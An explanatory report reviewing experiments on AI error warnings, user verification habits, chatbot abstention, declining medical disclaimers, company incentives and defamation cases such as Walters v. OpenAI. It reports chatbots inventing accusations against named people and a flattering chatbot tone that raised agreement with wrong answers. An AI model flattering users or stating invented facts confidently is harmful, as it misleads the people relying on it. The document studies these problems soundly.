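Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short case descriptions, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, the researchers showed them a message, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students who saw the notice changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time, compared with 15.3 percent for those who didn't.

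This is weaker evidence against warnings than the paper's title suggests. The students gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people usually give to advice in experiments of this type, so a warning had little overreliance to reduce. The researchers had also written each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched wasn't necessarily making a mistake. And the sample was small for an effect of this kind. The 95 percent confidence interval includes both a halving and a doubling of the odds of switching.

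Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the same two-sentence notice on people who had read something misleading. Their first experiment divided 603 American adults into six groups. Some read only a one-sided article ChatGPT had written in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. Others read the article followed by the notice, and a control group read about a retired radio host. Everyone then rated statements about taxes and the economy.

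The article shifted readers' views, and the notice made no significant difference to the size of the shift. In a further test, the data were almost six times more likely if the notice had no effect than if it had one. But readers saw the notice only after reading the article, and they had no practical way to check the argument within the survey. The article also made a one-sided case for a contested theory, which is harder to check than an invented date.

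An older experiment found that a general warning can help. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 people 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were true, six contained a subtle fabrication and six an obvious one. In one case, the subtle fabrication changed a colour from white to pale violet, and the obvious one changed it to neon green. About half of the people saw a warning with every answer that it "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

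| | Without the notice | With the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle fabrications that people rated inaccurate | 25% | 32% |
| Obvious fabrications that people rated inaccurate | 48% | 57% |
| Average accuracy rating of true answers (out of 5) | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The last row gives the most support to warnings, because it means the notice didn't simply make people suspicious of everything. But people who saw the notice still missed about two thirds of the subtle fabrications, the kind a user would most need help with. They were also as likely as people who didn't see it to "like" or share a false answer.

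The results may differ from those of the other two experiments mainly because of the task. Nahar and colleagues asked everyone to rate the accuracy of every answer, so participants were already looking for errors and the notice encouraged them to look harder. Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that people in ordinary conversation seldom judge whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a booking is trying to make the booking, and a line of small print that never changes is a weak prompt to check the answers.

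A fourth experiment shows why a drop in overreliance isn't always an improvement. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people AI advice on logic problems from the American law school admission test and on estimating numbers from pictures. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the experiment compared a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, highlighting of the words with the highest model uncertainty, and advice that only implied the answer. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but people generally got no better at telling good advice from bad.

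A warning can make people more cautious about all answers, including correct ones. If 80 of a chatbot's 100 answers are correct, someone who accepts them all accepts 20 false ones. If a disclaimer leads them to reject a quarter of the answers at random, they accept only 15 false ones but also reject 20 correct ones. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, some participants even became more confident after making poor decisions about whether to follow the advice.

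### Longer warnings and trust

Explaining the risks better does make people trust AI less. In the first experiment by Spearing and colleagues, one group read a 174-word passage before the misleading article, explaining that AI systems pick up human biases from their training text and can make claims that are "outright false". This group trusted AI-generated information less than people who had read only the article, but the article influenced both groups' views on tax about equally.

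The researchers suggest that the readers didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the argument. Their second experiment, with 620 people and an article that cited invented experts and statistics, supports this. A longer passage about AI's flaws again lowered trust without significantly reducing the article's influence. A short correction after the article, which told readers that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading and summarised the objections to the theory, did reduce it. With both the passage and the correction, the article had no detectable influence. (The correction alone didn't do significantly better than the passage alone, so the ranking of the two is uncertain.)

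Companies can't easily copy this result, because a company that knows an answer is false would do better to withhold it than to publish it with a correction.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested a more elaborate warning about health questions on 500 American adults. The comparison group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", at the bottom of a simulated chat. The others first went through a series of cards. Each card described one risk, gave an example of a bad answer and explained what was wrong with it. For each card, people had to wait five seconds and then rate its importance. Everyone then read the same five conversations, with answers ChatGPT wrote in January 2026.

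The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about AI in general. Adding an explanation of how language models work made no significant further difference. The effect also depended on the task. People who had seen the cards were less inclined to choose a chatbot over web search for medical questions and for help in living with a disability, but they still preferred a chatbot for company when lonely.

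However, the cards didn't make people more confident that they could decide when to use a chatbot for health questions. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without. People who knew more about AI did gain confidence from the cards, while people who dislike analytical thinking lost some.

Every group in this experiment saw some notice, so it can't show what effect the usual one-line warning has. Zhou and colleagues also asked people how they felt about chatbots but didn't test whether they would accept or reject a chatbot's answers. Less trust is an improvement only for people who trusted chatbots too much before. The cards seem to have reached some of these people, since they lowered trust more among those who knew less about AI, who had been the most trusting. But no company makes its users read a set of cards before asking a health question.

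Some critics fear that disclaimers make people trust AI more. Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that this can happen because people take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. In his experiment, 52 people rated short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer in small type, bold type or a banner and some with none. The placement didn't significantly affect how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. People who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the bold version, so the question can't have measured influence very well.

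The claim that disclaimers raise trust is based on written comments. One participant felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. Such comments show that some people react this way, but not that the reaction is common. If anything, the larger experiments suggest the opposite. The notice in the study by Nahar and colleagues lowered people's ratings of false answers, and the cards lowered trust. Zhou and colleagues do cite research in which certification labels raised trust in AI systems and made people less vigilant, but a certification label, unlike a disclaimer, endorses the product.

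### Cues tied to a particular answer

The simplest targeted warning is an expression of doubt in the answer itself. In 2024, Kim and colleagues had an AI search tool begin some of its answers to medical questions with words such as "I'm not sure, but". This reduced overreliance, according to *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). People could also search the web, and those who did agreed with the tool less blindly and were more accurate. Even so, people with the tool got fewer answers right than people without it.

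Expressing doubt helps only if the model does so about answers that are likely to be wrong. In 2025, Steyvers and colleagues compared language models' confidence, measured by their internal probabilities, with how reliable people thought the answers were, and found that people overestimated the models. When the researchers changed the wording of the models' explanations to match their internal confidence, people got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, according to Blanchard and colleagues. This supports the proposal by Yona and colleagues that models should say how sure they are of each answer.

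Companies could also tell users which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. When Cabrera and colleagues did this in 2023 for AI systems in three areas, people found more of the errors and relied on the systems more appropriately. Blanchard and colleagues consider this approach promising but say the evidence is thin. They found no study that tested the same people on both high-risk and low-risk subjects, so nobody knows whether users would check a drug dose more carefully than a film cast if a company told them which was riskier.

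In a 2025 experiment by a team that included Kim, people relied more on an AI's answers when they came with an explanation, even when the answers were wrong. They also thought these answers were better and asked fewer follow-up questions. Source links reduced reliance on wrong answers, as did explanations that visibly contradicted themselves. Blanchard and colleagues think this is because a link makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to check.

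However, Warren and colleagues point out that people in that experiment clicked on a source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. The names of the sources may therefore have mattered more than their contents. The researchers had picked accurate, high-quality sources, whereas commercial products choose their links automatically. A reputable name can then make a false answer more believable, as with the *Financial Times* link that Bing attached to its invented scandal about Boris Johnson.

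Warren and colleagues therefore removed the names and put the evidence next to the answer. They showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict, its degree of certainty and two documents they could click to open in the same window. Participants then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. They most often named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not it gave an explanation.

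In an early trial, people spent so much time reading the evidence that they ignored the AI they were supposed to be judging. The researchers had to add a five-minute limit and reword the task before people paid attention to it. This suggests that people are willing to check evidence when it takes a single click, although these participants knew that judging claims was their job. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents, so the people most likely to accept a wrong verdict were less likely to use the evidence against it.

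### Who checks, and when

Most people already know what is in the general warning. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2 percent said it never does. Users and non-users gave similar answers. So when users don't check AI output, it is mostly not because they are unaware that it can be wrong.

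Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about their own habits, 75 percent said they check AI output at least sometimes and 13 percent said they always do. Those who check gave reasons such as having caught errors before or not wanting to send a client something false. Among those who don't, some use AI only for things that don't matter, and some said checking would use up the time AI had saved them. One wrote that checking "seems to defeat the purpose of AI". Others trust AI, in one case because "it has access to the entire internet".

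About one in nine said they check an answer when it looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it catches only errors that users already have some reason to doubt. Kelley and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, recognise this problem.

The researchers also showed people possible notices and let them highlight the words they found helpful or unhelpful. People preferred instructions such as "Double-check for accuracy!" to statements that AI makes mistakes. Several wanted to know how often AI is wrong, on which subjects, and how to check quickly, which is information the usual notices leave out. The researchers advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings. But they measured which wording people like, and nobody has shown that people who see the preferred wording check more.

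What people say about their habits may also differ from what they do. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to record people's behaviour. They gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could open a web search with a button next to the chatbot or use any other source, and they earned an extra 10 pence for each correct answer.

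Checking was mostly a personal habit. Of the participants, 82 opened at least one website other than an AI tool for every one of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. Only 54 checked some questions and not others, which is what users would do if they followed the advice to check important information. People checked more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but they did not check significantly more often when the chatbot was wrong.

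People who trusted chatbots more opened fewer websites. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as existing before the task, but they measured it afterwards, so checking or not checking may have influenced the answers. The share of people who never check could be higher in everyday life, because these participants knew the extension was recording them. The researchers also excluded people who rushed through the survey and always agreed with the chatbot.

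In the experiment, participants who consulted a second AI tool were significantly more accurate, but those who opened more ordinary websites weren't. This is partly because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict and used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was which individual man-eating animal has killed the most people. The answer is a tigress from Champawat, in India, but the chatbot named the *Anopheles* mosquito, and a search finds many pages about how deadly mosquitoes are. A person could read several of them, feel reassured, and miss that the question was about one animal.

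The chatbot's tone also mattered. About half of the participants used a version that gave the same answers with emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!" When this version was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high as with the neutral version. Making a chatbot friendlier may therefore undo some of the caution that its warning produces.

### Accurate models and poor decisions

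Fixing the model's errors doesn't guarantee that users make good decisions either. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name the possible condition and the kind of care to seek. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right kind of care 56.3 percent of the time. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people with a model's help identified a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right care less than 44.2 percent of the time, no better than the control group.

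The models could usually identify the condition, but most of the people using them did not. The failure occurred somewhere in the conversation, which tests like AA-Omniscience leave out. The models are now old, and newer ones may be better at getting the details they need from users. Still, the result suggests that a good model score doesn't mean a company has done enough. It also doesn't support general warnings, because a notice that the model may be wrong doesn't help a user who has misunderstood a correct answer or left out a symptom.

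AI errors can mislead experts too. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 percent did. The researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for one group, and that group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse. The course may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no comparison group of doctors who hadn't taken it. But it didn't fully protect the doctors, even though 20 hours of training is a far stronger intervention than a one-line warning.

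These physicians seem to have been swayed more easily than the medical students who rarely changed their diagnosis. One possible reason is that the students had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's opinion, while the physicians could consult it as they worked, which is how most people use a chatbot.

### Repeated notices and everyday use

People tend to stop responding to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. Psychologists call this habituation. General AI warnings seem likely to cause it, because they appear with every answer in the same words and the same place, and a user who checks an answer will usually find it correct.

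Todkar cites earlier research on warning fatigue and thinks his own participants show it, because for paragraphs about AI they rated the influence of a banner at 3.11, compared with 3.12 for paragraphs with no disclaimer. A difference of 0.01 between small groups is too small to show fatigue, and a participant who reads about ten paragraphs has little time to get used to warnings. Habituation to AI warnings is plausible, but none of these experiments measured it.

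Growing trust in the answers is separate from habituation and may matter more. Some of the people surveyed by Kelley and colleagues said they had stopped checking because the answers were usually right. A company could fight habituation by changing the notice's look or wording, but this would do little for users who have read and understood the notice and decided from experience that they can ignore it.

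Short experiments can't follow either process. Participants spent about 8 to 10 minutes on the experiments by Spearing and colleagues, 16 on the one by Nahar and colleagues, 20 on the one by Yazan and colleagues and 24 on the one by Zhou and colleagues. Many people, by contrast, have used chatbots for years. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that long use can also weaken the skills people need to judge an answer. If so, a warning to check answers would become less useful over time, even for users who kept following it.

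Ibrahim and colleagues also searched a public database of 1,339 AI incidents for cases in which people had relied on a system without proper checks. The number of these cases has risen over the past decade as more people use AI, and their share of all incidents has stayed substantial. But the database includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so it can't show how often people rely on AI without coming to harm.

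None of the experiments on general warnings took place inside a real product, where people ask their own questions and have their own reasons to care about the answers. Providers are in the best position to run such an experiment. They could hide the warning from some users at random and compare how often the two groups open a source or ask the model to confirm a claim.

Participants also had little to lose. Higher stakes might make people more careful, and many of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed said they check when the result matters. But lawyers have a lot to lose, and a public database that Blanchard and colleagues cite had catalogued 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. Nobody knows how many other lawyers caught an invented citation before filing, or how many of them checked because of a warning.

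## What companies gain and lose by warning instead of fixing

General warnings change users' behaviour very little, but they are cheap. A company writes the warning under the chat box once, and showing it with another billion answers costs almost nothing. Most ways of preventing errors make every answer slower or more expensive.

### The cost of preventing errors

Retrieval is one of the cheaper methods. When Anthropic began selling web search to developers in May 2025, it charged $10 per thousand searches, or one cent each. At that price, a company whose chatbot ran one search for each of a billion answers a day would pay $10 million a day, or about $3.7 billion a year. A company with its own search engine would presumably pay less. Repeated checking multiplies the computation instead. Kalai and colleagues tested a method that answers twice and compares the results, which takes three runs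 instead of an ordinary chatbot's one.

A human reviewer who earns $30 an hour and spends two minutes on each answer costs a dollar per answer, a hundred times as much as the search. Reviewing a billion answers a day would take more than four million people working eight-hour shifts.

These costs are why a company can't have people check everything, but they are a poor reason to skip checks altogether. If one question in a hundred concerned drug doses, legal deadlines or accusations against named people, running searches for only those questions would cost $100,000 a day. The company would first have to recognise such questions, which it would also have to do to target its warnings.

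Cost is an inferred motive for warning users instead of fixing errors. When Altman explained in 2023 why ChatGPT wasn't made to answer only when nearly certain, he said people would like it less that way.

### Whether users leave when a model declines

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, developed that argument in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, an article published in The Conversation in September 2025. He predicted that if a model followed OpenAI's advice and said "I don't know" to, say, 30 percent of questions, users accustomed to confident answers would soon abandon it. He also pointed out that estimating uncertainty takes extra computation, an expense he considered justified in fields such as medicine or chip design, where errors are costly, but not in a consumer chatbot.

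Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested how people react when a chatbot declines to answer. They showed 599 American adults 18 questions each, with replies that seemed to come from a chatbot. For one group, half of the replies were true and half were hallucinations. For the others, the chatbot declined two or four of the questions, sometimes giving a reason, such as having found conflicting information.

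People were most satisfied with true answers. They were more satisfied with hallucinations than with refusals, even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the true answers. On a five-point scale, refusals without a reason scored about 1.2. Giving a reason raised the score to 1.9 when the chatbot declined two questions but made no significant difference when it declined four.

Although people disliked the refusals, they rated the chatbot as a whole about the same whether it declined none, two or four of the questions. The rating covered trust, usefulness and whether they meant to use it again. Only people with a strong dislike of uncertainty rated the refusing chatbots lower, by about 0.4 points.

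The experiment made abstention look worse than it should have because refusals replaced true answers and hallucinations in equal numbers. The chatbot that declined some questions was therefore no more accurate on the ones it answered, whereas a well-trained chatbot should be more accurate. Other parts of the design made abstention look better than it should have. The highest refusal rate was 22 percent, below Xing's 30, and participants didn't need the answers and had no rival chatbot to switch to.

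Votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models, come closer to real use. Nahar and colleagues cite Pasch's analysis of these votes, which found that users heavily penalised refusals on ethical grounds. Users may react differently when a model says it doesn't know the answer. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), which also deals with refusals of unsafe requests, reports that flat refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial answers the least. A model that lacks a fact can also give the part it knows and suggest where to find the rest. *KGHaluBench* (2026) recommends this after finding that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of its questions.

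Companies can measure how many users come back after a refusal, but outsiders have only rough substitutes, such as ChatGPT's growth after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The small reasoning model in the GPT-5 family declined to answer far more SimpleQA questions than its predecessor did. OpenAI reported about 700 million weekly users in August and 800 million in October. Growth had many other causes, and most users may hardly have noticed the change because everyday questions are easier than SimpleQA's. Still, ChatGPT did not lose its audience when it became more willing to decline, so Xing's prediction, if it holds at all, must apply to much higher rates of refusal in ordinary use.

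### How the company's share of the harm affects its choices

A small model with invented numbers shows how much depends on who pays for errors. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the company and a wrong answer costs the user 9. The company bears a share *s* of that cost, through damages, refunds or lost customers. Declining is worth nothing either way. If the AI is right with probability *p*, the company can expect to gain

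*p* − 9*s*(1 − *p*)

from answering. This is positive when *p* is greater than 9*s*/(1 + 9*s*), which is the rule for exam penalties again, with a penalty of 9*s*.

The last column of the table shows the most a company would pay, per hundred answers, for a check that corrected five wrong ones. Each correction earns the company 1 for the right answer and saves it 9*s*.

| Share of the harm the company bears | It answers when confidence is above | Most it would pay for the check |
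|---|---|---|
| all (*s* = 1) | 90% | 50 |
| half (*s* = 0.5) | 82% | 27.5 |
| a tenth (*s* = 0.1) | 47% | 9.5 |
| none (*s* = 0) | 0% | 5 |

Suppose an AI is 60 percent sure of its answer to a question, and the harm to the user from answering averages 3.6. A company that bears a tenth of that harm expects to gain 0.24 if the AI answers. A company that bore all of it would expect to lose 3, so it would have the AI decline.

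Even a company that bears none of the harm from wrong answers gains by replacing them with right ones, because it sells right answers, but it gains nothing by replacing them with "I don't know". This fits the AA-Omniscience scores, where much of the past year's improvement came from greater knowledge. However, Google's more cautious models show that companies with similar incentives can choose differently.

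Users' dislike of refusals lowers the confidence threshold for answering most when the company bears little of the harm. If the company lost 0.5 from annoyed users with each refusal, the threshold would fall from 47 to 21 percent at *s* = 0.1, but only from 90 to 85 percent at *s* = 1.

However, making the company bear all of the harm isn't necessarily best. The model leaves out what a right answer is worth to the user. If that is also 1, answering has a net benefit for the company and the user combined whenever confidence is above 82 percent. A company that bore all the harm would withhold worthwhile answers when its confidence was between 82 and 90 percent. In this example, the company would choose correctly if it bore half. Volokh's fear that heavy liability suppresses accurate information is therefore reasonable, but it supports a lower share, and a share near zero would cause a much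 larger error by leading the company to give answers that do more harm than good.

A warning can lower the harm of 9 by leading users to catch errors, and it can lower *s*, the company's share, by persuading a court or the user that the user is to blame. The experiments on general warnings suggest that the first effect is small. Suppose a warning doesn't help users catch errors but cuts *s* from 0.2 to 0.1. The minimum confidence at which the company should answer would then fall from 64 percent to 47 percent, so users would get more false answers because of the warning.

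Nobody has measured *s* for a real chatbot. Damage to reputation adds to *s* only when someone discovers an error and blames the company, so subtle errors may cost the company nothing. Legal liability can make the company pay for some errors that don't damage its reputation, such as a false accusation that its victim discovers months later, but only if the victim can afford to sue.

### Why medical disclaimers disappeared

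The warning under the chat box seems to drive away few users, but a caveat inside an answer is harder to ignore. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) examined how the use of one such caveat, the medical disclaimer, had changed. In early 2025, they gave models released since 2022 a set of 500 commonly searched medical questions. They also asked the models that accept images to interpret 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions. They submitted every question and image three times.

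A disclaimer counted only if the reply made clear that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of replies to the written questions that had one fell from 26.3 percent for models from 2022 to 12.4 percent for 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included a disclaimer. For images, the reported average fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025.

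The fall in disclaimers is more certain than its size. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2025 figure for images doesn't match the results for individual models, because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to 69 percent of its replies about chest X-rays and about 26 percent of the others. A simple average of that year's four models would be about 10 percent for images, and the same method produces the 0.97 percent figure for written questions. Sharma and colleagues reached the models through developer interfaces, so their counts leave out any notice that a consumer app displays around the answer.

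GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, included a disclaimer in 81 percent of its replies about mental health but in only 0.3 percent of those about the safety of medicines and how they interact, where an invented fact could do serious damage.

No company has published its reasons for dropping medical disclaimers, so the two main explanations are both inferences. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human–AI interaction at MIT, suggests a commercial reason. Without a disclaimer, he says, people worry less about false medical advice and use the product more. The other explanation is that more accurate models need fewer disclaimers. In the image tests, models with more accurate diagnoses included fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. But newer models tend to be more accurate, so anything else that companies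 changed over those years could produce a similar correlation. And while greater accuracy could justify using fewer disclaimers, it could hardly justify removing them all.

Later research points to a third possibility, that companies replaced disclaimers with advice to see a doctor. Sharma and colleagues did not count such advice, but Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They sent 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025, and 97 percent of the replies indicated that the patient should consult a professional. Grok 3, which had included no disclaimers in the earlier tests, told patients outright to see a professional in 89 percent of its replies.

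In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) counted referrals and disclaimers separately in November 2026. They collected 35,055 replies from 41 models to questions about mental health. An AI judge found that 85 percent recommended a professional and 11 percent included a disclaimer that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice. People who checked a sample of the replies found referrals in 74 percent, compared with the judge's 85 percent. More than half of the models included the disclaimer in fewer than 2 percent of their replies, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus included it in 91 percent. Flathers and colleagues saw no clear trend across model generations, so not every company followed the decline up to 2025.

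How often a model includes a disclaimer also depends heavily on the prompt. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o included disclaimers in 97 percent of its replies about children's hip X-rays, but in the tests by Sharma and colleagues, the rate for chest X-rays had fallen to 1 or 2 percent by late 2024. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports that ChatGPT 5 added a disclaimer to every written answer about back pain but to none of its answers about images. A company that wanted a dependable warning would have to add it outside the model.

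"See a doctor" is more useful to a patient than "I am not a doctor" because it gives them a next step. It may also suit the company better, since it sends the patient to someone who can catch a mistake and doesn't make the answer sound less authoritative. But neither warning identifies which part of the answer might be false.

### When caution serves the company

One documented motive for caution is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models list this among their objectives, as *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. On medical matters, the guidelines tell the models to provide information but not definitive advice.

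Chen and colleagues studied how cautious advice affects medical care. In an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a Chinese hospital, they let randomly chosen patients use an AI chatbot before seeing a doctor. The chatbot attached cautions to 88 percent of its mentions of antibiotics and 91 percent of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but when it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5 percent of the time.

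Access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 percent, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23 percent. Only 17 percent of patients with access used it, so the effect on those who did was several times larger.

The researchers attribute the pattern to fear of liability. A company might be sued over a drug its chatbot recommended, whereas patients and hospitals pay for an unnecessary test. This too is an inference, and OpenAI's guidelines can't prove why a chatbot in a Chinese hospital behaved as it did. Doctors also have good medical reasons to discourage antibiotic overuse. But the experiment does show that caution has drawbacks and that they may fall on people other than the company. The same is true of a warning that tells users to check everything.

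### When errors cost the company customers

Business customers have more power than individual users to penalize a company for its errors, because they buy in bulk and can compare suppliers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) mathematically analyses a market in which one provider sells access to a model to several competing firms. The provider can profit from making the model safer even if accidents don't directly damage its own reputation, because its income depends on the firms' fees and a safer model can be worth more to them. This result is theoretical and concerns safety accidents in general.

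Professionals may also mind refusals less than the general public does. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. For about half of them, the adviser withheld advice on two decisions, after explaining that it would advise only when that was likely to help. Everyone then received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions. Among the people who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance of that advice was 53 percent if the adviser had sometimes abstained and 38 percent if it never had. Among the rest, acceptance was 68 percent with abstention and 73 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

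The adviser abstained at random, so abstaining did not make the advice it gave any better. The gain may partly reflect how the other adviser behaved. On the two decisions where the first adviser abstained, the other recommended an alternative that was no better than the sound choice the person had already made, and people who think they know a subject may dislike that. Even so, the result suggests that abstention is less of a risk for a company selling to lawyers or analysts than Xing's argument implies.

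Some errors have embarrassed companies enough to make them withdraw a feature. In December 2024 the BBC complained that Apple's AI had summarised its news alerts with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple first promised to make clearer which notifications were AI summaries. In January 2025, after more errors, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps. It brought them back later that year as a feature users had to turn on, with a warning that summarising may change a headline's meaning.

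In November 2025, Google removed Gemma, one of its openly available models, from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn had written to Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, that Gemma had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her. Google said it removed the model because people who weren't developers had been asking it factual questions, a use Google had never intended, but the senator's letter probably mattered too. Developers could still use Gemma through other channels.

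The injured parties in both cases, a national broadcaster and a US senator, were powerful. Apple and Google had a strong reputational reason to act on those errors, but an ordinary person with the same complaint could not have counted on the same response. The share *s* therefore depends on the victim as well as the company.

### Who bears the risk in business contracts

When a firm builds a chatbot on another company's model, their contract divides the risk between them. The standard commercial terms of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 made the business customer responsible for judging whether the output was accurate and suitable. They also generally limited the model maker's liability to the fees the customer had paid over the previous year. A firm that had paid $60,000 in that year and lost $500,000 because of the model's false answers could recover at most $60,000, and only if it could show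 a breach of contract.

Use policies can also shift the work of checking to customers. Anthropic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that its policy treats diagnosis and patient care as high-risk uses and requires a qualified professional to review any content or decision that AI assisted. That is a sensible rule for a hospital, but the hospital has to pay for the professional's review.

A firm that serves customers with a supplier's AI model may be unable to pass the losses from its errors on to those customers. Air Canada had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot promised him a discount, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts. The passenger dealt only with the airline and had no contract with whoever supplied the technology. Such a firm has good reason to demand that its supplier provide a more reliable model or share the losses.

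In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each accepted a comparable risk by promising, with conditions, to defend business customers against claims that their models' output infringed copyright. The companies' standard terms contained no similar promise about false statements. One likely reason is that false statements are much more common than copyright suits and depend more on how the customer uses the model. Another may be that customers haven't insisted on one. A large customer can negotiate better terms, but a dentist's office that adds a chatbot to its website probably can't.

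Insurers are starting to exclude the same risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude claims arising from AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A firm with such an exclusion has to pay for its chatbot's errors itself, so it may demand more from the model maker, add human review or drop the chatbot.

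In 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began to sell cover, developed by the company Armilla, for losses caused by faulty AI tools. Armilla first assesses how well a tool works, and the policy pays if the tool later performs worse. If a chatbot was wrong 5 percent of the time when assessed and its error rate stayed the same, the policy would not pay. The firm that runs the chatbot would have to prevent those errors, cover the losses itself or leave them to its customers.

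## Whether a warning protects the company in court

People who suffer losses from a false answer can sue, and the company will usually point to its warnings. It can argue that no sensible reader would have taken the answer as fact, or that it took reasonable care by warning users. It can also cite its terms of use as a contract, but those terms bind only people who agreed to them, and many of these plaintiffs never used the product. Courts in Georgia and China have accepted arguments based on warnings, but in both cases the plaintiff had lost nothing. A court in Munich rejected a similar argument in a case where the false statements had damaged two businesses.

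### A reader who knew better

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the Georgia case, the only person known to have read the false statement was Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand. He was researching a lawsuit by a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, against the attorney general of Washington state. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the whole complaint, and ChatGPT replied that it had no internet connection and couldn't read the document. After he tried several more times, ChatGPT produced a summary which said that the complaint accused the foundation's treasurer, Mark Walters, of embezzlement.

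Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation. OpenAI (2024) asked for summary judgment, which a court can grant without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. The court granted it in May 2025 on three grounds, each enough to end the case.

One ground was that the answer had no defamatory meaning. In Georgia a statement is defamatory only if someone could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. The court considered "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position", which was unusual. He had a copy of the real complaint and a press release about it, and according to Eric Goldman's blog he sat on the foundation's board. He had seen ChatGPT produce "flat-out fictional responses" before, and within an hour and a half he knew that the accusation was false.

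The court also relied on OpenAI's warnings, some of which were specific to Riehl's request. ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the document and that its knowledge stopped at a date before the lawsuit began. These warnings gave him much better reason to doubt the answer than a reader would have after asking an ordinary question about Walters and seeing only a line saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The court reasoned that a user like Riehl would have tried to verify the accusation before believing it, which many real users don't do.

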